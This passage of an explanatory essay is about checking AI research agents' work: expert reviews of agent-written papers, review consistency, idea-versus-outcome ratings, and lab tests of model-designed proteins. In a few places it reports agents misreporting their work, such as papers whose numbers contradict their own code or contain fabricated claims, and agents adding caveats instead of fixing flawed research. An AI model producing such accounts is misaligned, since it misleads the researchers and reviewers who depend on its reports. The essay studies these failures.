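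Better records can reduce that time. In Jin, Yang and colleagues' *VeriGraph* (2026), the agent links each claim to the calculation or earlier claims behind it, and each calculation to the raw data, so a reader can go straight to the doubtful step. Jin and colleagues say the links show where a claim came from but don't establish that it is true. In the mouse study, such a record would have led a reader from the conclusion to the correlations, but a biologist would still have had to notice that they were the wrong evidence.

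### Judging a whole paper

A paper can consist of accurate statements and still be poor research. Kirgis and colleagues found two teams with unpublished machine learning papers and gave an agent each team's research question, six days and $3,000 of model use. The teams then reviewed the resulting papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering but tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

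Few reviewers could know the questions better than these authors, who had worked on them for months. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They reviewed only two papers, because such careful reviewing takes days.

Ordinary peer review is quicker and much less consistent. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. As Kirgis and colleagues report, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, then each accepts about 12 or 13 that the other rejects. So about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by the other committee. Cohen's kappa is then

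(0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.33,

which is lower than for GDPval's experts. Getting one AI-written paper accepted is therefore weak evidence that an agent does good research, particularly if its developers submitted several.

### Research ideas before and after 100 hours of work

Reviewers have even less to go on when they judge a proposal. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such judgments match ratings of the completed research. Experts had already read and rated a set of research ideas about language models, some from human experts and some from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one and wrote a short paper on it. New reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, rated the finished projects.

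| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas when judged from reading alone. After the projects were completed, they scored slightly lower, though there were so few projects that this difference could be chance. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and that difference was statistically significant on all four measures. For most measures, an idea's score before the project was only weakly correlated with its score afterward.

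A funding committee that chose proposals by reading them would have favored the AI ideas and gained nothing by doing so. The model is old, and newer ones may propose ideas that work better in practice. But even expert readers couldn't reliably tell which ideas would succeed. The final scores were also opinions, although the reviewers now had experiments to examine. Researchers may also carry out their own ideas better than the participants carried out someone else's.

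The first check is attractive because it is quick. Reviewing a finished project took less than an hour, about a hundredth of the time it took to carry out the idea.

### From a computed shape to a medicine

Checks take even longer when they require physical experiments. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design small proteins that attach to a chosen target. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and the site on each where the new protein should attach, then wrote code to generate shapes for the new proteins. Specialized biology models supplied the amino acid sequences and helped select candidates. OpenAI's research partner Onava then made and tested 322 candidates.

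| Check | Question | Rough delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed score | Does software predict that the protein will fold as designed? | Minutes to hours | Used to choose the candidates |
| Laboratory binding | Does the real protein attach to the target? | Weeks | 35 of 322, or 10.9% |
| Function | Does attaching change what the target does? | Months | Not yet known |
| Medical use | Does it help patients without harming them? | Years | Not yet known |

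The computed score is available almost at once but is furthest from the goal. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, about an earlier protein project, says that such scores are often of limited value because it is unclear whether improving them makes proteins more useful. In the 2026 experiment, all 322 proteins were chosen partly on the basis of computer predictions, and almost nine in ten failed to bind.

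The rate also varied widely between targets. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 18 of the 35 successes were for one target, IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA. The rate was much higher in a separate test that started from antibodies known to work. The model redesigned the parts that bind the target, and 128 of 182 still bound. An average over such different tasks would be a poor measure of how good the model is at designing proteins.

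The 10.9% also depends on how strictly the researchers chose what to test. In a hypothetical case, two versions of a computed filter each screen the same 10,000 designs, 100 of which would bind.

| Filter | Proteins tested | Proteins that bind | Success rate | Good designs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 258 | 60 | 23% | 40 |
| Strict | 60 | 30 | 50% | 70 |

The strict filter has more than twice the success rate but finds half as many useful proteins. An earlier study with RFdiffusion, a specialized protein model, reported higher success rates than OpenAI's, but differences in selection and in the definition of binding could explain some of the gap.

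Binding is only the start of drug development. One of the five targets, PD-L1, is a protein that some cancers use to escape the immune system. A drug has to block that effect, but a protein can attach to its target without changing the target's activity, as Kasanmascheff notes in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets*. OpenAI says researchers also need to find out whether the new proteins are stable and whether they attach to anything else. A protein that passes all these tests in cells may still not help a patient.

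An agent can shorten this path by proposing a drug that already exists. Robin, an agent system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, suggested the glaucoma drug ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, another eye disease, and people ran the laboratory experiments, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program will offer complimentary access*. Doctors already know something about ripasudil's safety, but only a trial can show whether it helps with macular degeneration.

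### AI reviewers and predicted results

When agents produce papers in days, the wait for expert reviews and experiments becomes the bottleneck. AI reviewers could remove part of that wait. Kirgis and colleagues' agents asked AI systems to review their drafts over dozens of rounds. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research, so their papers stayed poor.

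Other AI reviewers have been much too generous. Salunkhe and colleagues collect several examples. In one study, AI reviewers gave AI-written papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave the same papers 3.8. In another, one judge model rated 14% of AI-written papers as comparable to human-written ones, and another rated 82% that way. In a third, an automated review accepted 10 of 45 AI-written papers, but 59% of the human reviews of those ten reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

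A reviewer who sees only the paper can't know whether the experiments took place. *Into the Unknown* (2026) therefore gives the judge, GPT-6 Astra, the agent's code and files along with the paper. The judge examined 135 papers by nine agents and found 90 that didn't match their own code and 85 with numbers that contradicted the evidence. Only 21 passed every integrity check, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), and none of those also met the requirements for completeness and scientific quality. If each paper were allowed to fail up to a tenth of the integrity checks, 31 would pass, so some papers failed narrowly, and the judge may have been wrong about some of them. Still, AI reviewers look most useful for finding mismatches between a paper and its code, which takes a person hours.

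Training a model to imitate human reviewers is less promising. *PaperScorer* (2026) has AI models predict whether a paper was accepted. But if two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, a model that perfectly predicted one committee's decisions would be wrong about the other's on a quarter of the papers.

Predicting an experiment's result could save more time than predicting the review. Language models have surpassed human experts at predicting neuroscience results, according to the title of a study that *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) cites. Beating experts may not be a high standard, since experts' first ratings poorly predicted the outcomes of Si and colleagues' projects. R&D World also reports that Google's Co-Scientist took two days to produce a hypothesis matching a mechanism that a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing. An agent can therefore find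 a good hypothesis quickly, but people could recognize this one as correct only because the team had already done the experiments.

Predictions are most useful for deciding what to test first. A laboratory that can make 322 proteins has to choose them somehow, and even an unreliable score may be much better than picking at random. But the laboratory may never find out about good designs that the score rejects. In the example with 10,000 designs, the loose filter rejects 9,742, including 40 that would bind. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of those 40, the laboratory would have to test about 700 rejected designs, more than twice as many proteins as Onava tested for all five targets.
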